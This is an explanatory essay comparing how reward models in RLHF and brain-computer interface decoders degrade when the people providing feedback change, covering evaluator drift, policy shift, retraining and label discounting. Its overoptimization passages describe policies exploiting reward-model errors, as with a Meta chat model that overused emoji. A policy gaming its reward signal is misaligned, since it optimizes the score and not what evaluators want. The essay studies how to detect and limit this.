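# Reward models when the people giving feedback change: what brain-computer interfaces show about drift, recalibration and uncertainty

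## How a change in the person spoils a reward model or a brain decoder

A reward model is a computer model that learns from human judgments how to score an AI system's outputs. Developers need one because much of what people want from the system, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply, has no answer key. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the AI system, a separate model called the policy, so that its outputs earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators are the people whose judgments train or test the reward model.

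A brain-computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. For example, when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, a cursor moves on a screen. The algorithm that translates the activity into commands is called the decoder. Like a reward model, it learns from a person, in this case by matching recorded activity to what the person was trying to do at the time.

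Reward models and brain decoders serve different purposes, but both are fitted to particular people during a particular period and used after it ends. If the people change, the model is out of date. BCI researchers face this problem almost daily. They and the builders of reward models can respond in four broad ways: collect new labels and refit the model, refit it without new labels, train on many people and periods from the start, or measure the model's uncertainty and act on it. The right choice depends on what has changed in the person, and understanding that requires knowing how the two models learn.

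### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers sample two replies to the same prompt from a language model and ask an evaluator which is better. Some ask for a rating from 1 to 5 instead, but according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as secondary data.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Neural networks naturally produce numbers that can be negative, so one writes p as e^r, where r is the score. The probability then becomes

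P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The margin is the gap between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the margin, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them (Lambert, *Lecture 2*).

Training looks for the scores that make the evaluators' actual choices most probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

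loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen reply is 2 points behind, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match how often evaluators chose each reply. A margin of 1.0 is therefore a factual claim that people will pick the higher-scoring reply about 73 times in a hundred.

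The model that produces the scores is usually a language model with one small added layer, which takes the model's internal state at the end of the reply and outputs a single number. Developers typically make only one pass through the comparison data, to avoid overfitting. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry assumption "a useful approximation."

### How a decoder learns from cued movements

The best long record of a decoder going out of date comes from *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025). The main participant, T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He had two small grids of 96 electrodes each in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand.

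To fit a decoder, the researchers show T5 a target on a screen, and he attempts to move his hand as though steering the cursor there with a joystick. Every 20 milliseconds, the system records the firing rate (the rate of nerve impulses) on all 192 channels. The researchers can't observe his intention directly, so they assume he is aiming straight from the cursor's current position to the target and use that direction as the label. Linear regression then finds the weights D that minimize the sum of ‖y − Dx‖², where x is the list of 192 firing rates and y is the direction from cursor to target. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. In later use, the same weights turn new firing rates into a cursor velocity.

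A linear decoder works because many cells in the motor cortex have a preferred direction. A channel's firing rate is roughly b + a·cos(θ* − θ), where b is the channel's average activity, a is how strongly it responds to direction, θ is the direction the person intends, and θ* is the direction at which the channel fires most. Changes in the baseline (b) and changes in the tuning (θ* or a) harm the decoder in different ways.

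### Five years of drift in one person

A baseline shift adds the same unwanted push to every command, so the cursor pulls to one side, but the commands still follow the person's intention. In one of T5's sessions, an old decoder had an R² of −0.21. R² is the share of variation that predictions account for, and a negative value means they were worse than always guessing the average. When the researchers updated only the average firing rates, R² rose to 0.23.

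A change in tuning is worse because the old weights then decode the wrong direction from the same activity. In another session, Wilson and colleagues updated the averages, but the old decoder still scored −0.016, while a newly fitted one scored 0.53.

They then measured both changes across 73 sessions between 2016 and 2021. For the baseline, they divided the size of the constant push by the strength of the decoded signal when the cursor was far from the target and T5 was pushing hardest. An index of 0 means no bias, and an index above 1 means the bias is stronger than his best effort. Within a session, the average was 0.12 on the data used for fitting and 0.24 on held-out data. When they tested a decoder one to two weeks after fitting it, the median was about 0.79, which they described as "high enough to render control almost impossible."

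To track changes in tuning, they treated each decoder's weights as a vector and measured the angle between vectors from different sessions. Two decoders from the same session already differed by 41°, presumably in large part because each was fitted to limited, noisy data. After one to two weeks the angle was 71°; 90° would mean the two decoders had nothing in common. Median R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21 over the same period. The researchers corrected the baselines before computing those scores, so the loss is mostly due to changes in tuning.

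These data come from one man, T5, and Wilson and colleagues raise the possibility that his signals are unusually unstable. They cite a study of monkeys in which fixed linear decoders kept working for hundreds of days, but also other work that found instability in human users. The drift also does not always go in one direction. In a later month of testing, a decoder with fixed weights took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 and 3.6 on day 28, probably because T5's activity had moved partway back.

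Recordings from outside the skull are no steadier. Cecotti, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, review systems that use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up signals through electrodes on the scalp. They find that the signals change within sessions, between sessions and between people, for reasons that include fatigue, wandering attention, drying electrode gel and the user's growing skill. They attribute much of this to covariate shift, in which the inputs come from a new distribution but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. A change in T5's tuning is more than covariate shift, because the same pattern of firing now corresponds to a different intended direction.

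### Three ways for an evaluator to change

Something similar holds for evaluators. Suppose that an evaluator's opinion of a reply is a weighted sum of how well it does on several criteria, plus a general level of generosity, plus some randomness. The generosity, the randomness and the weights can each change, and the consequences are very different. (Researchers who study exam marking draw similar lines: *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) looks separately for changes over time in markers' severity, in their accuracy and in how they use the scale.)

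An evaluator who becomes less generous rates everything lower, and anyone who tracks those ratings will conclude that the AI system got worse. The arithmetic is the same when a stricter evaluator joins and nobody's standards change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes such a case at a firm whose AI agent conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw trend went flat, although after adjustment for the reviewers the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

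If the evaluator marks everything down by h, the harshness cancels out in a comparison, because the margin (r(A) − h) − (r(B) − h) equals r(A) − r(B). This kind of drift therefore doesn't affect a reward model trained on comparisons, which doesn't need the correction that a decoder needs for its baselines. This holds only if the evaluator judges both replies under the same standard and the harshness falls on both equally. Suppose developers build pairs out of separate ratings. If one reply got a 4 in March and a slightly better one got a 3.5 in June, after the evaluator had become a full point harsher, the pair ranks the worse reply higher. An evaluator who has become harsher about long answers takes more off the longer reply, which is a change in the evaluator's weights.

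Evaluators can become less consistent when they are tired, bored or rushing to finish. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) represents this in the Bradley-Terry formula by dividing the margin by a noise scale β, so the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B becomes σ((r(A) − r(B)) / β). When β is 1, a margin of 1.0 gives a probability of 73%. If β doubles, the effective margin falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Evaluators still choose the better reply more often than not, so a reward model fitted before the change still ranks the two correctly, but it is now overconfident because it predicts 73% agreement where the actual figure is 62%. This does a good deal of harm if someone uses the percentages to decide which outputs need a human check, but none if they only want the ranking.

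Refitting the reward model on the noisier labels corrects its overconfidence but also brings its scores closer together. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. If the gaps between scores halve while the penalty stays the same, the penalty has twice as much weight relative to the reward, and the policy learns less from the same preferences.

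Inconsistency can in principle make an evaluator's choices uninformative or even reverse them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses models that multiply the margin between two replies' scores by a trust factor for each evaluator. The factor is positive for a reliable evaluator, zero for one whose choices carry no information, and negative for one who systematically picks the worse reply. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust factor together leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show which evaluators are reliable and which systematically pick the worse reply.

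The third change is in what the evaluator cares about. For example, an evaluator might give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and brevity a weight of 0.5. If reply A is one point better than reply B on accuracy and one point worse on brevity, A's margin is 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the evaluator prefers A 62% of the time. If the weights switch, the margin is −0.5 and the evaluator prefers A only 38% of the time. The evaluator is just as careful as before and no harsher overall, but the old reward model now ranks this pair, and every pair like it, in the wrong order.

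This is the counterpart of a change in tuning and can be measured in the same way. The angle between the weights (1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0) is 37°, which is less than the angle between two decoders from one of T5's sessions. The comparison is only algebraic, since the decoder angles include estimation noise and the angle between these weights does not, but it shows that a reversal can happen without the evaluator's values completely inverting.

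People do change how much weight they give to different qualities. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes developers who kept revising their criteria as they graded the outputs of language models, which the paper calls criteria drift. Lambert goes further and lists drift "during and after labeling" among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. How large such changes are in practice is a separate question. They are hard to detect because a reward model combines accuracy, brevity, tone and everything else into one number, which can't show that the balance among them has moved. If half the training labels date from before the swap and half from after, the 62% and the 38% average to 50%. The model learns that people are indifferent between A and B, though they never were, and the pooled data look the same as if people had labeled carelessly.

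### What evaluator drift is not

Evaluators make careless errors even when their preferences don't drift. An evaluator who sees the same close pair twice in an afternoon may well choose differently the second time. Such errors don't trend in any direction over time, and with enough labels they tend to average out. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. The relation they had found between the amount of data and the achievable reward still held, though a little less tightly. Their judge was a large reward model standing in for people, but more labels also help against noise when the judges are people. If those labels all date from last year, though, they only give a more exact estimate of what evaluators wanted then.

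Policy shift is harder to distinguish from drift, because it also makes a reward model less accurate over time. In policy shift, the evaluators stay the same and the outputs change. The reward model was trained on replies from the original language model. As the policy trains, its replies look less and less like those, so the reward model has to score kinds of replies it never saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited labels on the original replies would not fix this. A reward model of limited flexibility learns the best fit to the replies it was trained on, which is generally not the best fit to other replies. In a small two-dimensional task where the true reward was known, the policy's true reward rose and then fell as the reward model lost accuracy.

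Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by how likely the current policy is to produce those two replies, divided by how likely the original model was. The full numerator and denominator also each contain the probability that an evaluator prefers the first reply to the second, but these probabilities cancel because the evaluators have not changed. If the evaluators had changed, the probabilities would not cancel, and no reweighting by the policy's own probabilities could correct the error. Policy shift is therefore a covariate shift in Cecotti and colleagues' sense, while a change in what an evaluator gives weight to alters the relation between reply and label. On a summarization task, with a fixed model as judge, the method raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. About two thirds of that gain came from loosening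 the penalty without correcting the reward model, and each figure comes from a single training run.

In a real project, the two problems are hard to separate. The developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* changed their criteria in response to the outputs they saw, so a policy that starts to write differently can itself cause its evaluators to drift. Scores alone are not always enough to tell whether the policy or the evaluators changed. Zhang and Esposito could adjust for a strict reviewer because two reviewers had scored the same batches. If both reviewers had become stricter together, the scores would have looked just as if the agent had got worse. The solution is to have the judge score items that cannot have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, does this for AI judges with a fixed set of items whose human labels never change. If the judge's scores on those items change, the judge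 has changed.

### Where the comparison with decoders breaks down

A decoder's input is the brain signal, so when T5's neurons change, the change appears in the numbers the decoder receives every 20 milliseconds, and nobody has to label anything. Researchers can track the drift in average firing rates and subtract it. T5 also sees the cursor veer off and steers against the error. His corrections give some indication of where he wanted to go, so Wilson and colleagues can infer his targets and use them to refit the decoder.

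An evaluator, by contrast, affects a reward model only through the labels. After training, the model's inputs are a prompt and a reply, so a change in the evaluator's opinions affects neither the inputs nor the scores. Evaluators also don't usually see the scores, so they have no opportunity to adjust their behavior in response. Methods that compare new inputs with old ones can therefore help detect a change in the person using a decoder, but in a reward model they will mostly detect policy shift.

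The other difference is that a BCI user tries to avoid the decoder's errors, while training can lead a policy to exploit the reward model's. BCI users do adapt to the decoder, and Cecotti and colleagues count this learning among the causes of changing signals. But T5 wants the cursor on the target, so he has every reason to avoid commands that the decoder misreads. A policy is trained only on the score, so reinforcement learning pushes it toward whatever the reward model rates highly, including replies rated highly by mistake. Earlier experiments, which Aouad and colleagues take as their starting point, found that as a policy moves away from the original model, the true reward first rises and then falls. Their own analysis suggests that the distance a policy can safely move grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when the judge never changes.

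The problem is worse when the evaluator does change, as the example of accuracy and brevity shows. Under the old weights, a policy that gives up one point of brevity for one point of accuracy gains 0.5. Training will keep rewarding that trade for as long as the policy can make it. After ten such trades, the reward model scores the policy 5 points higher, but the evaluator, who now cares more about brevity, would score it 5 points lower.

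## The case for collecting new human labels and retraining regularly

The most direct response to a change in a person is to collect new labels from them. For a decoder, the person makes another round of cued movements, which are used to fit new weights. In one of T5's sessions, this worked when updating the average firing rates had not. For a reward model, evaluators compare more replies and developers retrain the model on their answers.

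The argument for new labels is that nothing else shows an evaluator's current opinion. The prompts and replies don't reveal that an evaluator's weights on accuracy and brevity have switched, but fresh comparisons will show reply A winning 38% of the time instead of 62%. About fifty comparisons of such pairs are enough to tell the two rates apart. A model fitted to the new labels learns the new margin of −0.5 whether the evaluators became less careful, changed their priorities or were replaced, so developers don't need to know the cause in advance.

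### How retraining became routine

AI laboratories started to retrain their reward models because of a different worry, policy shift. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward models and policies about once a week on fresh human comparisons. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the aim was to fix reward models that had become unreliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. In 2023, Meta also gathered comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2, and had people compare the latest model's replies before each new round of training. The practice is now standard, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as "an ongoing post-training process rather than a one-time algorithm."

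*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record from a real product. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. As new batches of human comparisons came in, the researchers retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, then tested each reward model on every batch. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each reward model predicted correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

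| Newest labels in training | Batch of 23 Sept 2024 | Batch of 18 Oct | Batch of 18 Nov | Batch of 29 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model did much worse on every later batch of finished conversations. When annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies as they went, the model scored between 50% and 51% on later batches, which is no better than guessing.

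This probably reflects changes in the conversations rather than evaluator drift, although it looks like drift. Each batch contained new conversations, many of them with a newer version of the chat model, and Nie and colleagues deliberately kept the annotation guidelines almost constant so that old and new labels would agree. It also fits this explanation that the September model had lost as much accuracy after 25 days as after three months, since a gradual change in standards should reduce accuracy further over time. The December model also predicts September's labels slightly better than the September model did. If annotators had reversed their standards in between, a model trained on both sets of labels should have lost accuracy on one of them, unless the conversations indicated which standard applied.

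### Overoptimization

Retraining on fresh comparisons is mainly a defence against overoptimization, in which a fixed reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward rises and then falls. Asking people at every step would be too expensive, so researchers usually study the problem with a model in place of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which a large "gold" reward model labels the comparisons and a much smaller reward model learns from those labels. Researchers can then see when the two models' scores diverge.

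Wolf and colleagues used this arrangement to test four rounds of retraining. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better reply in each pair. A new reward model, about a hundredth the size, learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

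In the same study, training on all the labels from every round worked better than training on only the newest batch or on a fixed-size sample from every batch. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was also safest. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one.

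The advice to keep every label depends on the gold model staying fixed. A label from the first round is still correct in the fourth, so more labels can only help. If the labels came from human evaluators whose priorities switched halfway through, the same advice would produce a reward model that scores A and B equally.

Regular retraining did not fully protect Meta either. Nie and colleagues report that one reward model, trained on comparisons from user conversations, scored version 12 of the chat model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, when 50–65% was normal. Another, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial with real users, one of the two main measures of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely moved. Version 12 also used far too many emoji. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and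 treats anything above 65% as a warning. It also changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data to reduce the emoji, and later versions used fewer. This is a small example of how developers can change a model's standard by having people apply the new one when they label.

### Correcting for policy shift without new labels

New labels may not be necessary if only the policy has changed. Ackermann and colleagues regard fresh human comparisons as costly and slow to collect, so their off-policy correction reweights the old ones. They train the policy against an ordinary reward model for 100,000 samples, then pause to calculate the weights and retrain the reward model with them. When they resume training the policy, the penalty keeps it close to where it was at the pause rather than where it started, because the new reward model should be most accurate there. They retrain the reward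 model once or twice in total.

In three runs with a small language model, this raised the average win rate on summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is less clear that the weights caused the gain. The raw ratios vary so much that they make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair of replies that has become a million times more likely then counts only 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed. With weights this close to equal, it makes sense that most of the gain came from moving the penalty.

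The correction can't deal with evaluator drift, and most of the evidence for regular retraining doesn't address it either. Wolf and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues used judges that never change, and Meta tried to keep its human standards constant. Their results show that a reward model must be updated as the policy changes. It must also be updated as its evaluators change. This follows from how labels work, and T5's decoders show the equivalent for brain signals, but these experiments did not test it.

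### Giving recent labels more weight

If evaluators do change, developers must decide what to do with the old labels. Continuing to train on only the new ones erodes learned preferences that nobody meant to change. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a language model learned first from comparisons about harmlessness and then from comparisons about helpfulness. Its average margin on the harmlessness comparisons fell from 0.925 to 0.707, although nobody had decided that harmlessness mattered less. To limit such losses, *HPSv3++* (2026), which updates an image reward model to cover newer image generators, restricts each update to directions that should disturb the old predictions as little as possible. This is sensible when the old predictions are still right, but after evaluator drift it would also protect the outdated ones.

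*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) keeps the old labels but gives them less weight as they age. Its method, Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO), builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a reply's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing it and the original model's. The score also includes a term that is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The discounting works equally well with an ordinary reward model.

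The first change is to let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

What developers want is the set of scores at the present time, T. Each comparison therefore contributes this much to the loss:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T)),

where t is the time step at which the evaluator made the choice and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. Apart from the factor at the front, this is the ordinary loss. Training treats every old label as if it were about today's preferences, but trusts it less the older it is. As γ approaches 1, the method turns into ordinary DPO.

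With γ at 0.95, the newest label has a weight of 1, a label 14 steps older has a weight of 0.95^14, or 0.49, and one 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08. Suppose evaluators gave equal numbers of labels at each of 100 steps, and halfway through they swapped how much they cared about accuracy and brevity. Without discounting, the model estimates that they pick A 50% of the time. With discounting, the newer half of the labels carries 93% of the total weight, and the estimate is just under 40%, close to the true rate of 38% after the switch.

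Discounting takes time to work, however. If the switch happened only 10 steps ago, the old labels still carry 60% of the weight. The model then predicts that evaluators pick A 52% of the time, so it still ranks the pair in the wrong order. At this discount, the new labels take about 14 steps to outweigh the old ones.

### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues let preferences change on any schedule, as long as the total change is bounded. If θ_t is the list of weights that describes the best policy at time t, the distances between each θ_t and the next must add up to no more than a known number B.

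For example, moving from weights of (1.0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0) uses up 0.71 of B, the distance between them, whether the change happens overnight or in a straight line over a year. Switching back uses up another 0.71.

The analysis splits the error in two. One part comes from having too few labels and the other from having labels that describe old preferences. A lower γ reduces the second part but makes the first one worse. The theory sets the balance at

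γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)),

where d is the number of weights. With two weights, 100 time steps and one switch, this gives a γ of 0.94. Four times as much drift would lower it to 0.88.

The main result bounds regret, which is how much less true reward the trained policy earns at time T than the best possible policy would. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods need only 4 times as many, but they assume that preferences never change.

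The guarantee covers only a simple class of policies, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and it requires labels from every time step. If evaluators keep changing at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound no longer shrinks as labels accumulate. It shrinks only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of labels. Using the guarantee also requires a value for B, which people running labelling projects don't have.

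### How well discounting worked on artificial drift

Son and colleagues tested only artificial drift. Their simplest test simulated 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did clearly worse. A sliding window, which drops all labels older than a set age, eventually did as well as NS-DPO, but only if its length suited the drift. Windows long enough to reach back into the period of change did worse.

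They then trained a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of altered data:

- **Opinions of different countries.** The labels began as American answers to survey questions about global issues and shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the date into the prompt and training as usual made little difference.
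- **A sudden change of judge.** One reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one took over at step 51, 66 or 81. The gap between NS-DPO and the methods without discounting reached as much as 20 points when the change was recent and affected most of the pairs.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favoured the more helpful reply and later the safer one. When this happened gradually, NS-DPO was more than 10 points ahead of ordinary DPO.

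These results show that discounting works when drift is very large. In the tests with a change of judge, the two judges disagreed on at least half of the pairs. The researchers say that NS-DPO merely matched ordinary DPO when the judges disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. Few labelling projects are likely to see most of their comparisons reverse.

For the shift from helpfulness to safety, they also calculated γ from the time of the change, which real developers would have to guess. Their formula gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81.

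### What discounting costs when nothing has changed

If evaluators haven't changed, their old labels are as useful as new ones, and discounting them wastes information. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 per step, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 steps contain about as much information as 3,850 unweighted ones.

Son and colleagues reply that this waste does no harm in practice. They ran NS-DPO on a version of the data with no drift, and it did as well as ordinary DPO. They conclude that developers who don't know whether their evaluators have drifted can safely use NS-DPO.

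This is reassuring, but one such test isn't conclusive. It used 10,000 comparisons, and perhaps 3,850 were enough for the task. The test set had 500 pairs, too few to reliably detect a loss of a point or two. The test also didn't train a policy against a separate reward model, which is where small errors get exploited. Wolf and colleagues did train policies this way, with a judge that never changed, and dropping the old labels led to worse policies than keeping them. Dropping labels is harsher than discounting them, so the loss from NS-DPO probably lies between these two results, and is likely to be greatest when labels are scarce.

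The right discount also depends on how fast evaluators are changing. Researchers have studied this mostly in bandit problems, in which an algorithm learns the payoffs of different options by repeatedly choosing among them. *DARLING* (2026) notes that discounts and sliding windows work well only if they match the speed of change, which is usually unknown. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that, for a standard sliding-window algorithm, no window length gives the best achievable long-run performance, even if the payoffs change at most once. In simulations of slow change in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026), algorithms that periodically restarted from scratch did no better than one that discounted old data, although its discount was set using the true amount of drift.

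### Forgetting only what has changed

A label's age is a crude guide to whether it is out of date. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate, but giving older labels less weight also weakens the evidence about accuracy.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to forget more selectively. The system picks one of several replies for a user, predicts the rating and then receives the real one. It also tracks how large its errors usually are for that user. When an error is larger than usual, the system becomes less certain about replies with similar features and tries out alternatives. Its confidence about everything else stays the same.

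They tested this on real ratings that 1,500 people gave to replies from 21 language models, and simulated drift by turning some users' ratings upside down. These are the average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 when half of the users had flipped:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice of reply | 0.542 |
| Model that never updates | 0.541 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Regular updates, no deliberate exploration | 0.601 |
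| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best reply every time | 0.875 |

When three quarters of the users had reversed their preferences, the model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random. Updating on new feedback made the biggest difference of any single step, which strongly supports refitting when preferences actually reverse. With no drift, PEARL's extra caution barely lowered the score, from 0.684 with regular updates alone to 0.681.

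The experiment is weaker evidence about people who change one preference and keep the rest, because inverting a user's ratings reverses all of that user's preferences, including any preference for accuracy. The information that stayed valid was mainly about users whose ratings weren't inverted, so the advantage over a sliding window may come largely from retaining that information.

### New labels can also be worse labels

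All of these methods assume that newer feedback is better. But tired evaluators may start picking the shorter reply because it is quicker to read, and their labels would look exactly like those of people who have come to value brevity. At a γ of 0.95, the last 10 of 100 steps carry 40% of the weight, against 10% without discounting. Fatigue that lasts for 14 steps can reverse the model's ranking, just as a considered change of mind would. PEARL has the same weakness, since a tired user's ratings also produce unusually large errors. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for moral judgments, and no weighting scheme can determine which changes a reward model ought to follow.

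Developers may also struggle to tell whether retraining has helped. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from user conversations and tested it against the choices of single annotators. Its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training, but on pairs where three annotators all agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. The training had worked, but single labels were too noisy to show it. Collecting three labels for every test pair triples the labeling cost.

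Retraining is also slow. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) treats an AI system as a set of feedback loops that run at different speeds, the slowest of which changes the model's weights. The policy keeps using what it learned from the old labels until enough new ones have come in and training has finished.

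## The case for recalibrating without new labels

Collecting new labels interrupts the person who has to provide them. To refit a cursor decoder in the usual way, a paralysed user has to stop writing an email or reading a book and steer the cursor to a series of prescribed targets. If the signals drift as quickly as T5's did, this can become a daily chore. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023) add in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* that the user then has to learn to control the refitted decoder, because it responds differently from the old one.

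BCI researchers therefore want to recalibrate while the person keeps using the device. They argue mainly that the task can supply the missing labels. Someone writing wants to produce words, and someone moving a cursor wants to reach something on the screen. A decoder that has started to fail still gets some of the output right, and the rest can often be inferred from knowledge of the task. The decoder then trains on these inferred answers, called pseudo-labels.

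### Mapping new recordings onto old ones

Distribution alignment needs no labels of any kind. It keeps the old decoder and transforms the new recordings so that their statistics match those of the recordings the decoder was trained on. The idea is that the brain still expresses the same intentions, but in different coordinates, so the old decoder should work again if researchers can find the conversion.

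The version that Wilson and colleagues studied most closely begins with factor analysis, which summarizes the activity on all 192 channels as a smaller number of shared patterns. Researchers run it once on the old recordings and once on the new ones. Each run produces a table of loadings, L, showing how strongly each channel takes part in each pattern. They then look for the rotation O that minimizes

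‖L(old) − L(new)·O‖,

a calculation known as Procrustes alignment. It uses only the channels whose loadings have changed least, because a channel that now picks up a different neuron would distort the result. After the rotation, the old decoder can read the new activity.

Other versions use neural networks. One network transforms the new recordings while another learns to tell the transformed recordings from genuine old ones, and training continues until the second network can't do so reliably. In a variant called Cycle-GAN, another network maps the transformed recordings back, and training penalizes differences between the result and the original recordings. Ma and colleagues compared these methods on recordings from six monkeys. One day after they had fitted a decoder, Cycle-GAN kept its R² within 0.02 of that of a freshly fitted decoder, and Procrustes alignment kept it within 0.11. The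 gap grew over the following weeks with every method.

Alignment can fail because it matches only the overall pattern of activity, not which activity goes with which intention. When a person moves a cursor in all directions about equally often, the activity forms something like a ring. A ring looks the same after any rotation, so an alignment can match old and new recordings perfectly and still send every movement 30° off course. Only the stable channels rule this out, and their number falls over time. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this is why alignment often failed on T5's data.

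### Correcting decoded text with a language model

In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used the structure of English instead. They tested their method, Continual Online Recalibration with Pseudo-labels (CORP), with T5, who attempted to write sentences by hand, one letter at a time.

A neural network turned his brain activity into a probability for each letter and punctuation mark. A small language model, trained on how English words follow one another, searched for the most likely sequence of words, and a larger one, GPT2-XL, chose among the best candidates. For example, if the network's most likely letters spelled "I will cakl you", the language models would probably correct this to "I will call you." The system already needed this step to produce readable text. CORP also treated the corrected sentence as what T5 had meant,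 and trained the network to produce it from the same brain activity.

Training on one sentence at a time can make a network lose what it learned earlier or overfit a few seconds of data. CORP therefore mixed each new sentence with stored older ones and added artificial noise to the recordings. Each update stopped once the training loss fell below a set level, because further training would have fit the network to the mistakes that remained in the pseudo-labels. An update took about 9 seconds, while T5 took about 36 seconds to write a sentence.

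The trial lasted 403 days, with 15 sessions about a month apart. In each session T5 copied sentences shown on a screen, some with the original decoder, which stayed fixed, and others with CORP running. The fixed decoder got 26.5% of the words wrong on average, and CORP got 6.2% wrong. The researchers used the true sentences to measure the errors, but CORP did not train on them.

Fan and colleagues then used recordings from days 28 to 228 to compare several methods on the same sentences:

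| Recalibration method | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Distribution alignment | 23.0% |
| CORP | 3.7% |
| Training on the true sentences | 2.1% |

CORP achieved 92% of the improvement from true labels, although Fan and colleagues had tuned its settings further before this comparison. Alignment brought almost no improvement, but they tried only one alignment method. They think that handwriting involves more independent patterns of activity than moving a cursor, which makes a match harder to find.

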